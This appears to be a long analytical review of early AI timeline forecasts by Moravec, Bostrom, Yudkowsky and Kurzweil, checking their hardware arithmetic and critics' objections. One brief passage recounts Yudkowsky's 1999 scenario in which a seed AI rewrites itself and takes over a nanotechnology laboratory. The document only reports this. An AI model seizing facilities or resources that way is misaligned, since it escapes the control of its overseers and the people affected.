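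| 18 months | 1980s | 2027 |
| 24 months | Decades after the Second World War | 2037 |

Moravec wrote that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate". That rate, a doubling every 12 months, gives 2017, and he didn't explain why his date was later.

Moravec expected machines to match people some time after brain-equivalent hardware became cheap. He compared advancing computers to a flood that had already covered arithmetic and was now reaching chess. The highest peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, would be under water "within another half century", or by about 2048. His dates therefore left roughly twenty years between cheap hardware and human-level machines, but he never calculated that gap.

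### How his dates moved

Moravec's 1998 estimate was at least his fourth. He described most of the earlier ones in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He based another, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), on the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. The 1988 figures come from his book *Mind Children*.

| Written | Needed to match the brain | What would provide it | When |
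|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 operations per second | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1978 | A million times the power of a PDP-10 | $1 million of processors | About 1988 |
| 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 operations per second | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 operations per second | A $1,000 personal computer | Before 2030 |

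The 1974 date assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo program, which nobody funded. The 1978 date assumed that computing would get a thousand times cheaper in ten years. According to the price list Moravec published in 1998, the most computing power a dollar could buy increased only about 80-fold between 1977 and 1988.

Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold because he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes. That change alone should have delayed his predicted date by about five years, but the date stayed at 2030 because newer data showed that computing prices were falling faster than he had thought. The two changes happened to cancel, so the stable date isn't a sign that his inputs were reliable.

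### Does computing power set the pace?

Moravec opened a draft chapter, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, with his linking assumption, that computing power sets the pace of AI.

Moravec's main evidence was the history of robot vision. A program could follow a white line with 1 MIPS, track complex gray patches with 10 MIPS, as smart bombs did, and follow a road with 100 MIPS. He also used computing power to explain AI's slow progress between 1960 and 1990. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful in that period, but he calculated that AI programs were stuck at about 1 MIPS because researchers had to buy cheaper machines as their budgets shrank. After 1990, the power available to them began to double every year, and soon machines were recognizing speech and driving across the country. If he was right, the thirty years of slow progress were no reason to think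 that AI was centuries away.

Moravec's doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed. He thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

In March 1998, Hanson asked Moravec why, if progress depends on how much computing each researcher has, we shouldn't fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines became powerful enough. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have such machines in year 14, but he doubted that they could do all the necessary trial and error by then. His doubt was sensible, but it means that progress also depends on how much work researchers do, which his forecast did not estimate. Hanson replied that a complete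 model would need to include how many trials AI required and how quickly people and machines could carry them out.

Hanson also questioned Moravec's examples. He argued that many researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought slow computers were the obstacle. They had worked instead on problems where they thought the obstacle was a program's lack of knowledge, and Moravec hadn't shown that faster hardware would help with those. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. When Hanson pushed further, Moravec said that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances", and that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more of it. A forecast for the 2020s needs a stronger claim, because AI researchers would have vastly more computing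 power by then.

Moravec's best reply was to Włodzisław Duch, a computational intelligence researcher who said speed was only one necessary condition for human-level AI. Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is about a thousand times smaller than a person's, while the computers used in AI had been a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that early AI had no chance, but it doesn't show that adequate hardware is enough.

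### Bostrom's two thresholds

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom forecast when machines would surpass the human brain, not just match it. He defined a superintelligence as a mind that far surpasses the most capable people at almost everything, including creative science and social skills. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify, because they are much worse than one person at many things, such as holding a conversation.

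Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 as his lower estimate of the computing required and calculated the upper one himself. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with 5,000 synapses, and each synapse carries 100 signals per second of about 5 bits each. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. This assumes that every signal matters. Bostrom thought the brain was probably very redundant, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, so the true figure could be much lower.

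If supercomputers doubled in speed every 12 months, they would reach the lower estimate in 2004 and the upper one in 2015. If doubling took 18 months, they would do so in 2008 and 2024. AI researchers might then have to wait up to another decade before they could use machines that powerful.

Bostrom himself pointed out a weakness in each pair of dates. The earlier dates, 2004 and 2008, assume that 10^14 operations are enough, which requires programmers to replace each group of a thousand neurons with a much simpler program that does the same job. He acknowledged that they might not learn how to do this until they had already built a whole artificial brain without this shortcut, in which case the dates are irrelevant. The later dates, 2015 and 2024, rely on Moore's law, which he thought probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

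### Bostrom's argument about software

Bostrom argued separately that the software would be ready in time. He proposed that engineers copy the brain's basic principles by giving a large neural network a suitable initial structure, a few learning rules and plenty of sensory input, so that it would learn much as a child does. This plan would fail if evolution had hardwired too many special circuits into the brain for neuroscientists ever to untangle, but Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that it had.

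- The cortex is flexible. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features.
- The cortex has a very similar structure in different regions and even in different species.
- Humans pulled ahead of other animals too quickly, in evolutionary terms, for much detailed information to have built up in the new parts of the brain.

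These are reasons to think that people can discover the software, but they don't support any particular date. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years, which gives 2012. His only support was that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and that its tools were improving quickly. Unlike the hardware dates, which come with arithmetic that anyone can check, the software date is close to a bare assertion.

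Like Moravec, Bostrom blamed AI's past failures on weak hardware and concluded that this obstacle would soon be gone. Better hardware would be enough, however, only if weak hardware had been the sole cause of those failures. He expected superintelligence soon after AI reached the human level, because faster processors would speed up the AI and engineers could copy skills from one system to another.

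### From a "case" to a probability

In the abstract, Bostrom said he would outline the case for believing that superhuman AI would exist within the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033. He didn't show how he chose that period. Adding a decade for researchers to get access to the hardware to the latest hardware date, 2024, gives 2034, close to the end of that period.

Bostrom's wording became slightly more cautious in the first year. In a version from December 10, 1997, Bostrom (1997) wrote that the necessary neuroscience might be available "well within ten, fifteen years". He later changed this to "perhaps fifteen years" but kept all the hardware dates the same.

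Bostrom later added postscripts to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* In August 2000 he reported that hardware was slightly ahead of schedule. He also proposed tracking how much computing $100 million could buy instead of the speed of a single processor, because engineers were increasingly linking processors together to gain power. In October 2005 he noted that computers had passed the lower estimate, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he wrote that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. He explained that he had deliberately called his argument a "case", and that someone could also outline a case against.

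This doesn't prove that he had lost confidence, since he gave no probability in 1997. But readers who took the abstract as a forecast only learned ten years later that he thought the event was less likely than not.

### When computers crossed the thresholds

The hardware forecasts turned out well.

| Threshold | Forecast | Crossed | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 (Moravec, 1988) | By 2004 | Robots could drive long distances but not do housework |
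| 10^14 in the fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 (Bostrom) | 2005 | No breakthrough in general AI |
| 10^17 in the fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 (Bostrom) | 2018 | Superhuman at Go, but unable to hold a general conversation |
| 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s (Moravec, 1998) | About 2025 | Fluent conversation and useful programming, but clumsy robots |

Moravec reported that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers to reach 10^13 operations per second for about $6 million. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005. Summit passed 10^17 in June 2018, the same month OpenAI published its first GPT language model, which needed extra training for each task. Supercomputers doubled in speed about every 13 months from 1997, Bostrom's starting point, to 2005, and about every 17 months from then until 2018. Both figures are within the range Bostrom used.

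The date for the $1,000 computer is less certain. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1997 money, and can perform roughly 10^14 operations per second at peak. But that price excludes the rest of the computer, and Moravec based his figures on general-purpose computers, which are less efficient than specialized chips.

None of these crossings produced a machine that could do everything a person can. At the end of 2026, AI systems outperform experts at some kinds of intellectual work, but no system meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

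### Necessary but not sufficient

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Moravec could extrapolate the first. If forecasters don't know the other two, they can infer little about the date from when computers will match the brain's speed, because an AI might need far more computing power than a brain if its design is crude, or less if its design is excellent.

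Yudkowsky made this argument in an invented conversation with a Moravec who predicts strong AI for about 2010. This is unfair to the real Moravec, who expected only a $10 million supercomputer by then and titled the relevant section of his book "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. But the argument doesn't depend on the invented prediction, and one of Moravec's less famous forecasts supports it. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted that between 2000 and 2010 robots with a billion operations per second would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. By 2004 the company Seegrid was putting about that much computing power into vehicles that steered themselves by sight, but the household robots had not arrived by 2010.

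A defender could argue, perhaps correctly, that matching the brain takes more computing power than Moravec and Bostrom thought. In 2005 Bostrom calculated that simulating the brain at the level of detail planned by the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to model neurons realistically, would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. But if forecasters can raise the threshold whenever computers pass it without producing the predicted AI, no evidence can refute their forecasts.

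The better defense of dating AI from hardware is that the hardware had to come first. In 1978, Moravec compared AI to flight. He wrote that even a shingle will fly with a powerful enough engine, and that engineers learn aerodynamics fastest once they have some bad airplanes to experiment with. In the same way, cheap computing would let researchers test many crude programs and improve the ones that worked.

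This is a fairly good description of what happened. In 1997 Bostrom worried that backpropagation, which trains a neural network by adjusting its connections to reduce its errors, worked badly in networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Engineers with far more computing power now use it to train the largest AI systems. *scaling hypothesis revisited* credits the progress of such systems almost entirely to hardware and better ways of using it, and describes earlier papers with the right ideas but too little data and computing power to make them work. Software followed hardware without waiting for the neuroscience discoveries that Bostrom had expected by 2012.

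In 1998, Moravec expected factories to train robot minds on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into each robot. But he based his date on the computer needed to run such a mind rather than the much larger one needed to train it. Ajeya Cotra's later report on "biological anchors" estimated the computing needed for training.

The defense can't establish how long good software will take to follow cheap hardware. Bostrom's lower estimate has failed even with the extra decade he allowed for access, which ended in 2015. His upper estimate, with the same decade counted from 2018, doesn't expire until 2028. Moravec's date for the last human skills, about 2048, is more than twenty years away.

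## Eliezer Yudkowsky's early Singularity dates, 1996 to 2001

Moravec and Bostrom calculated when computers would match the brain, but they said much less about how fast progress would be afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to calculate that as well. In November 1996, when he was 17, he published an essay on the web called "Staring into the Singularity". In his announcement, he said he wanted to convey how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be. He also offered readers an interim meaning of life, to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The essay opens with an argument about computing speed that leads to a date, although forecasting was not his main purpose.

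### The halving series

Yudkowsky had posted a four-line version of the argument to the Extropians mailing list two days earlier. Spelled out, it goes like this.

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Researchers produce each doubling, so what matters is two years of their work.
3. Suppose AIs as capable as human researchers take over, running on the computers they improve. Once those computers are twice as fast, the AIs do two years' work in one.
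4. The first doubling therefore takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on.

The stages add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computing speed is infinite. In general, the whole process takes twice as long as the first doubling. After ten doublings the machines are about a thousand times faster and a day and a half remains. After twenty they are a million times faster and two minutes remain.

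The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of thinking and nothing except thinking takes time. Under those assumptions, the last period before the Singularity lasts four years, and the AIs get an infinite amount of thinking time during it, because each doubling gives them another two years. Yudkowsky used this argument to answer Hanson's objection that getting smarter might become harder as minds improved. He wrote that with "recursive Moore's Law" you could outrun any task, however it scaled.

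This doesn't fully answer Hanson, because designing faster computers might also get harder. If each doubling takes r times as much work as the one before, it lasts r/2 times as long, and the total is 2/(1 − r/2) years, provided r is less than 2. If r is 1.5, the process takes eight years instead of four. If r is 2, every doubling takes two years forever, as in the ordinary Moore's law.

Manufacturing time is also a problem. Suppose building the new machines takes six months of the original two years, and faster thinking doesn't shorten this. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, but always more than six months. Twenty doublings take 13 years instead of just under four, and speed never becomes infinite. A millionfold increase in 13 years would still be extraordinary, so the objection rules out infinite speed but not very rapid change.

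Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, rejected the first line of the argument. He thought computers were already in a "saturation zone", with memory hardly getting any faster. He expected one jump when parallel machines became mainstream, then a wait for nanotechnology once chipmakers reached the limits of their methods. He added that a mathematical singularity differs from the technological one.

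Yudkowsky soon described a much less regular process in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a reply to Max More's doubts about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. He considered a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people and improves its own code. It sets off an intelligence explosion only if each gain leads to another at least as large. If the gains shrink, the program gets stuck. He admitted that it might get stuck at exactly the human level while hardware doubled two or three more times. He thought this would last ten years at most, but he didn't calculate that limit.

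### When the four years begin

The series starts when AI reaches the human level but doesn't indicate when that will be. To get a year, Yudkowsky used the same comparison with the brain as Moravec and Bostrom. In a passage from the essay quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), he told readers to plug in the current speed of computers, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, "and the numbers match in: 2021". He added that he would like to do it sooner.

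*Nanotechnology*, a mailing-list message from November 1996, gives the numbers missing from the passage. The message recommends the essay and is almost certainly by Yudkowsky, who later referred to the same estimate as his own. It puts the brain at 10^17 operations per second, computers at 10^12 and the doubling time at 18 months. Closing this 100,000-fold gap takes 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, so computers would match the brain in late 2021. The halving series, starting at 18 months, then lasts three years, which puts the Singularity in late 2024. The message gives the date as "approximately 2025".

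If the essay used similar inputs, the last stage would begin in 2021, and quoting that year as Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity puts it about three years too early. The doubling time matters even more. With the two-year doubling time in the essay's opening lines, computers would match the brain in 2030 and the Singularity would come in 2034.

The calculation has the same gap as Moravec's and Bostrom's, because a computer as fast as a brain might still be unable to do a researcher's job. The message describes its own arguments as "actually totally implausible". In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI might need a hundred times the brain's computing power if programmers did a crude job, or a tenth of the brain's power if they did a very good one. That thousandfold difference alone moves the date by about 15 years.

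Supercomputers passed 10^17 slightly early, in 2018, but no Singularity followed three years later.

### Forecasts, goals and conditional projections

By 1999 Yudkowsky had begun to give other kinds of dates. One person can consistently give different years for a forecast, a goal and a conditional projection. A forecast is the date when someone expects an event, all things considered. A goal is the date by which they want it to happen and intend to work toward it. A conditional projection is the date when it would happen under stated conditions, which they may not expect to hold.

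Yudkowsky's date of 2020 CRNS for the first transhuman AI was conditional. CRNS stands for "Current Rate No Singularity", which presumably means that progress continues at its current rate and no Singularity speeds it up first. In the same message, he gave CRNS dates of 2015 for quantum computers and 2020 for quantum computers on the desktop. He thought the AI date would be easier to bring forward, because quantum computing needed an expensive laboratory, while AI needed only a desktop computer, a compiler and "an excellent mind". He hoped for AI in 2005, evidently because he thought his own mind was good enough.

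A month later, in the discussion *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) posted a "hoped-for timeline" that reads more like a story. Nothing much happens until 2007. On January 8, 2008, the Singularity Institute borrows the world's spare computing power to run a seed AI. By 9 a.m. the AI is rewriting itself, an hour later it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, and the Singularity occurs at 2 p.m. The timeline is not based on any calculation. A hundred months from October 1999 is February 2008, so the discussion's title may have determined the year.

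Yudkowsky (2000) set his clearest goal in *The Plan to Singularity*, a long strategy document. He called it an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future instead of predicting it. His target was 2010, preferably 2005, though he said this was "not the most likely date". He feared that nanotechnological weapons could wipe out humanity and wanted a superhuman AI to exist before anyone built them. He thought it equally possible that both technologies would develop more slowly, but wrote that people could not count on finishing by 2005 or on being able to wait until 2020. When he announced the plan on January 1, 2000, he added the condition that work would have to start soon.

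He kept this distinction in a later edition of the essay, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dated May 2001. He wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a "target date". He wanted it to happen in 2005 and thought he would have a reasonable chance if someone gave him $100 million a year. That target still includes a rough conditional forecast, because "a reasonable chance" implies a judgment about how hard the problem is. The Singularity Institute, which began in July 2000 and later became MIRI, hoped to finish in about 2008.

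Readers often ignored these differences. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger recalled that Yudkowsky's date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, as if all three were predictions of the same kind. A year later another reader thought Yudkowsky had predicted a Singularity in 2006, but Yudkowsky didn't remember doing so. The writer Kevin Kelly later listed 2005 as Yudkowsky's prediction.

Yudkowsky was partly to blame. He could have told Fehlinger that 2008 was a goal. Instead he explained why his expectations had changed.

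### Why the date moved to 2008

Yudkowsky replied to Fehlinger that his range still extended to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date. He gave four reasons for the shift.

- **His own project.** He had stopped imagining the seed AI as the work of the whole human race and had "figured out how to build the darn thing" himself on a cluster of ordinary computers.
- **A lower threshold.** Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so he thought the brain needed its enormous number of them mainly to get through work that a fast processor could do one step at a time. A spreadsheet would need massive parallel hardware too if it ran on a 200-hertz chip. He cut his estimate of the computing needed by three or four orders of magnitude.
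- **Faster progress elsewhere.** Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected. So had cognitive science and commercial AI, though to a lesser extent.
- **A different question.** He used to ask how absurd it was to think he would ever collect Social Security. Now he asked by when he had to do things if he wanted to do them before the Singularity.

Readers can put only the second reason into his original calculation. Three or four orders of magnitude are 10 to 13 doublings, or 15 to 20 years at 18 months each, which moves the hardware date from 2021 to between 2001 and 2006. If he was right, hardware would hardly delay AI, and the date would depend on the software, for which he had no estimate.

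The fourth reason is a change in the question rather than evidence about AI, and it can move the stated date by years even if the person's beliefs stay the same. Someone deciding whether to rely on a pension needs to know how late the Singularity might come, while someone with things to finish beforehand needs to know how early.

Yudkowsky's prediction depended mostly on the first reason, which nobody could check. Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked him where the design, the funding plan and the evidence were. Yudkowsky replied that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. The institute was still waiting for tax-exempt status, and would then have to finish the design, raise money and hire engineers before any work began. He said he was just picking the best argument he had and making his best guess, and wasn't making a career out of his argument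 about neurons any more than he had out of "the 10^17 ops/sec @ 2025 estimate".

### An estimate of the software

Three months later, he tried to fill the gap in *Human-level software crossover date*, a post to the Singularity mailing list SL4 (Yudkowsky, 2001). He reasoned that if software was the limiting factor, he should ask how much software the brain contains, and he made two estimates.

The first came from the anatomy of the cerebral cortex, which has about 100 areas, each with around six subdivisions called maps. He guessed that each map consists of 40 separately designed components. This gives about 600 major programming projects and 25,000 components.

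The second came from genetics. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data. If 2% of it is useful and 30% of that specifies the brain, the brain's design takes up about 5 megabytes, or 200 bytes for each of the 25,000 components.

He also estimated the processing speed, treating each of the cortex's 200 million small columns of neurons as running a routine of 20 instructions every hundredth of a second. This gives 4 × 10^11 instructions per second, less than half the speed given in the 1996 message for computers that already existed.

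Despite its title, the post contains no crossover date. To get one, Yudkowsky would have had to estimate how quickly programmers could write the components, and his figures applied only "*if* you know *exactly* what you're doing". Acquiring that knowledge could easily take longer than writing the code. He also undercut the estimate by writing that the software needed for AI was "not even vaguely" analogous to the brain's. He expected an AI to need 15 to 40 major systems instead of 100, but didn't explain how he got these numbers.

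### How well he supported each date

None of the dates comes with a complete argument.

| Written | Date | Kind | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | About 2025 | Forecast | Partly argued. Anyone can redo the calculation, but it assumes that brain-speed computers can do research. |
| "Staring into the Singularity" | 2021 | Forecast, probably for hardware | Partly argued, with the same gap. |
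| September 1999 | 2020 CRNS | Conditional projection | Asserted. When a reader asked for the source, he gave only his opinion of other researchers. |
| October 1999 | January 8, 2008 | Hope | Asserted. It is a scenario with no calculation. |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Goal | Partly argued. The danger of nanotechnology explains the hurry but doesn't show that the work could be done in time. |
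| January 2001 | Around 2008, up to 2020 | Forecast | Partly argued. He explained why the date moved, but not how he arrived at either year. |
| May 2001 | 2005 | Goal | Asserted. He named a budget but not why it would be enough. |
| May 2001 | About 2008 | The institute's goal | Asserted. He gave no reason for the year. |

In January 2002, Yudkowsky predicted that the Singularity would happen between 2005 and 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that the narrower range was his real guess, and that he had widened it at both ends until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it. This was a forecast with some uncertainty, but he based both ranges on intuition, and both have passed without a Singularity.

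### Disowning the dates

On his website, Yudkowsky now tells readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". He explains that he has been online since he was quite young and doesn't share this person's opinions.

One of those opinions, that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent, mattered a great deal for his goals. In December 2004, Yudkowsky said he had been wrong to think so. Someone who holds this belief has every reason to aim for the earliest possible date. Without it, a person with the same forecast may want a later one.

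It would be unfair to quote the early dates as Yudkowsky's current views. They still belong in his track record, because otherwise forecasters could avoid a bad record by disowning their failed predictions.

Yudkowsky has since been reluctant to name years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he said he feared that any probabilities he stated would be stupider than his intuitions. His early dates partly justify this worry, since his reasons for 2008 did little to support that date. But other people can't test an intuition until its owner states it as a claim, and a rough probability would at least let them do that.

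## Ray Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Unlike Yudkowsky, who changed his dates every year or two and then disowned them, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has kept his for two decades. He expects a computer to match human intelligence and pass the Turing test by 2029, and the Singularity to follow in 2045. He argues for the two dates differently. For 2029, he compares a $1,000 computer with one human brain, then explains where the software will come from. For 2045, he compares all the computing power that people build in a year with all human brains combined.

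### The law of accelerating returns

Both dates rely on Kurzweil's argument, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), that technology in general progresses exponentially because engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next. He also argued that people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which increases the growth rate itself.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 could buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

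Kurzweil accepted that no single technology can improve forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off. But when one technology levels off, engineers switch to another. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Unlike Vinge, he therefore had a reason to expect the trend to outlast the technology behind it. However, four successful switches don't guarantee that the next technology will be ready on time.

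Kurzweil also offered a small model in which computing power per dollar is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power times spending. If spending is constant, computing power per dollar grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. (Kurzweil made an algebra mistake and printed a slower-growing formula, but his equations do lead to a double exponential.) The model does not account for Hanson's objection that improvements get harder to find. If the difficulty rises in proportion to what engineers already know, the same equations give only ordinary exponential growth, even when spending grows exponentially.

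Kurzweil fitted this curve to his data:

**calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)**

The doubling time in this formula falls from about 14 months in 2000 to 8 months in 2045. For 2025 the formula gives 5 × 10^16 calculations per second. The graphics card that roughly met Moravec's threshold that year performs about 10^14, or 500 times fewer. From Moravec's 1997 computer to this card, the doubling time was about 17 months. Nvidia advertises 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second for the same card in the very low-precision arithmetic that AI can use, which shortens the doubling time to nearly 14 months. By either measure, computing has kept improving exponentially, but the law requires growth to speed up, and it has not done so since 2001.

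Kurzweil also applied the law to all of history. He plotted milestones from early life to the computer and found that the gaps between them shrank from billions of years for the first cells to a few years for recent inventions. He concluded that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That figure applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade, whereas a calculation with smooth growth gives about 15,000 years.

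### 2029: one brain for $1,000

Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023. By the time of *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005), he had lowered the estimate to 10^16 and moved the date to 2020. He assumed that the machines would use simple neural-network calculations, at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor, and estimated that this would save about six years.

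The 2020 date was too early. Even with the low-precision figure, a $1,999 card provided only a third of the necessary speed in 2025.

Kurzweil called brain-equivalent hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and, unlike Moravec, didn't claim that computing power sets the pace of AI. He forecast the software separately, in four steps.

1. Brain scanners double their resolution every year, and the amount of data from brain scans doubles about as fast.
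2. Scientists' ability to model the brain follows closely behind the data. By 2005 they had models of a couple of dozen regions.
3. By the mid-2020s they have effective models of the whole brain.
4. Engineers use the brain's methods to build machines that match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

The second step is the weakest. Kurzweil could measure the resolution of scanners, but he didn't say what resolution would be enough or why understanding of the brain should improve as fast as scanning. His dates also fit together poorly. In 2001 he thought the most practical way to capture every important detail was to send billions of microscopic robots through the brain's blood vessels, and he expected such robots by 2030. He later expected the models to be complete several years before 2030.

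Scientists did not have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. In 2024 they published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. AI developers instead created their software by training neural networks on huge amounts of text. Kurzweil had mentioned something like this in 2001, when he predicted that computers would read and understand documents by the second decade of the century and could then read all of the world's literature. But he called reverse engineering the "most compelling scenario" and based his timing on it. If a computer passes the Turing test by 2029, his date will have been correct, but mostly not for the reason he gave.

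### 2045: a billion times all human intelligence

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil set the Singularity in 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He estimated the computing power of all human brains at 10^26 calculations per second, based on ten billion brains at 10^16 each. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s, and people to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year's spending would buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

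Kurzweil considered dating the Singularity to the year when machines equal humanity, which he expected in the early 2030s. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he rejected that date because it would not yet mean a profound expansion of human intelligence. He thought exceeding humanity by a factor of a billion would, but he had no calculation showing that a million was too little or that a trillion was unnecessary.

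A smoothly rising curve has no special point, so the forecaster has to choose one. Kurzweil agreed that growth would stay finite. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), he compared the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past from outside, rather than to a point of infinity. The date depends heavily on the ratio chosen. The table applies his 2001 formula to spending of $1 trillion a year and doesn't reproduce the book's years exactly.

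| Computing built in a year, relative to all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2042 |
| A billion times | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 2055 |

The assumption linking computation to intelligence is also weaker than for 2029. Kurzweil treats a billion times the computation as a billion times the intelligence. That depends on the software from his first forecast and on extra computing power remaining useful at enormous scales. If software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, as in Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", a billionfold increase in computation would produce only a modest increase in intelligence.

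### Modis and the milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, recognized the data in Kurzweil's milestone charts because he had collected it himself. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explained that the lists of milestones behind the charts were much weaker than they looked. Only one, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", gave dates for the whole span from the big bang to the internet. Another had no dates, so Modis added them. A third consisted of Modis's own guesses, and a biology professor had posted a fourth online as a class assignment. Kurzweil then counted the average of 13 of the lists as another list and presented the total as 15 independent sources.

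Kurzweil wanted many lists so that the pattern wouldn't depend on one person's choices. This doesn't work if the lists share a bias. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, raised the possibility that there only appears to be an acceleration because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Someone had told him to add Facebook, saying it was as important as the internet. He doubted that people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

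The milestones don't support 2045 even if the data is sound. An exponential curve that Modis fitted to 28 of them put the next milestone in 2009, four more by 2021, and infinite change by about 2023. An S-curve fitted slightly better and put the next milestone in 2033. In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone predicted for 2009. A defender of Kurzweil could now nominate the neural networks of the 2010s, but that shows how much the prediction depends on who chooses the milestones.

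Modis also argued that all natural growth eventually follows an S-curve. Kurzweil replied that new technologies replace exhausted ones, and that the final limits lie far beyond the Singularity. Modis answered that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which levels off too. Their disagreement was therefore about how high the limit is, since both accepted that one exists.

Modis estimated the ceiling from the "knee" of the curve, the point where growth starts to look explosive. In 2006 he placed the knee at 3% to 28% of the ceiling for world population, American oil production and Moore's law. Kurzweil had said technology was near its knee, so Modis expected less than a hundredfold growth beyond that point. But Modis also showed that an exponential curve has no true knee, because where one appears depends on the scale of the graph. He considers the knee subjective, so he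 can't derive a reliable ceiling from it.

Modis's own forecasts had this problem. In 2012 he thought internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%. He also estimated that chips had already reached about an eighth of their maximum transistor count. The latest chip he considered, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, which implies a ceiling of about 25 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell graphics processors have 104 billion on each piece of silicon. Modis was right about the quality of the milestone data, but he expected computing to level off much too soon.

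### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the software half of Kurzweil's argument in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that researchers can get that software by understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely by 2045.

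Their main objection was what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. If so, understanding doesn't improve as fast as scanners do. They also argued that a map of the brain wouldn't be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their comparison with birds: an engineer can't learn how birds fly from their anatomy alone.

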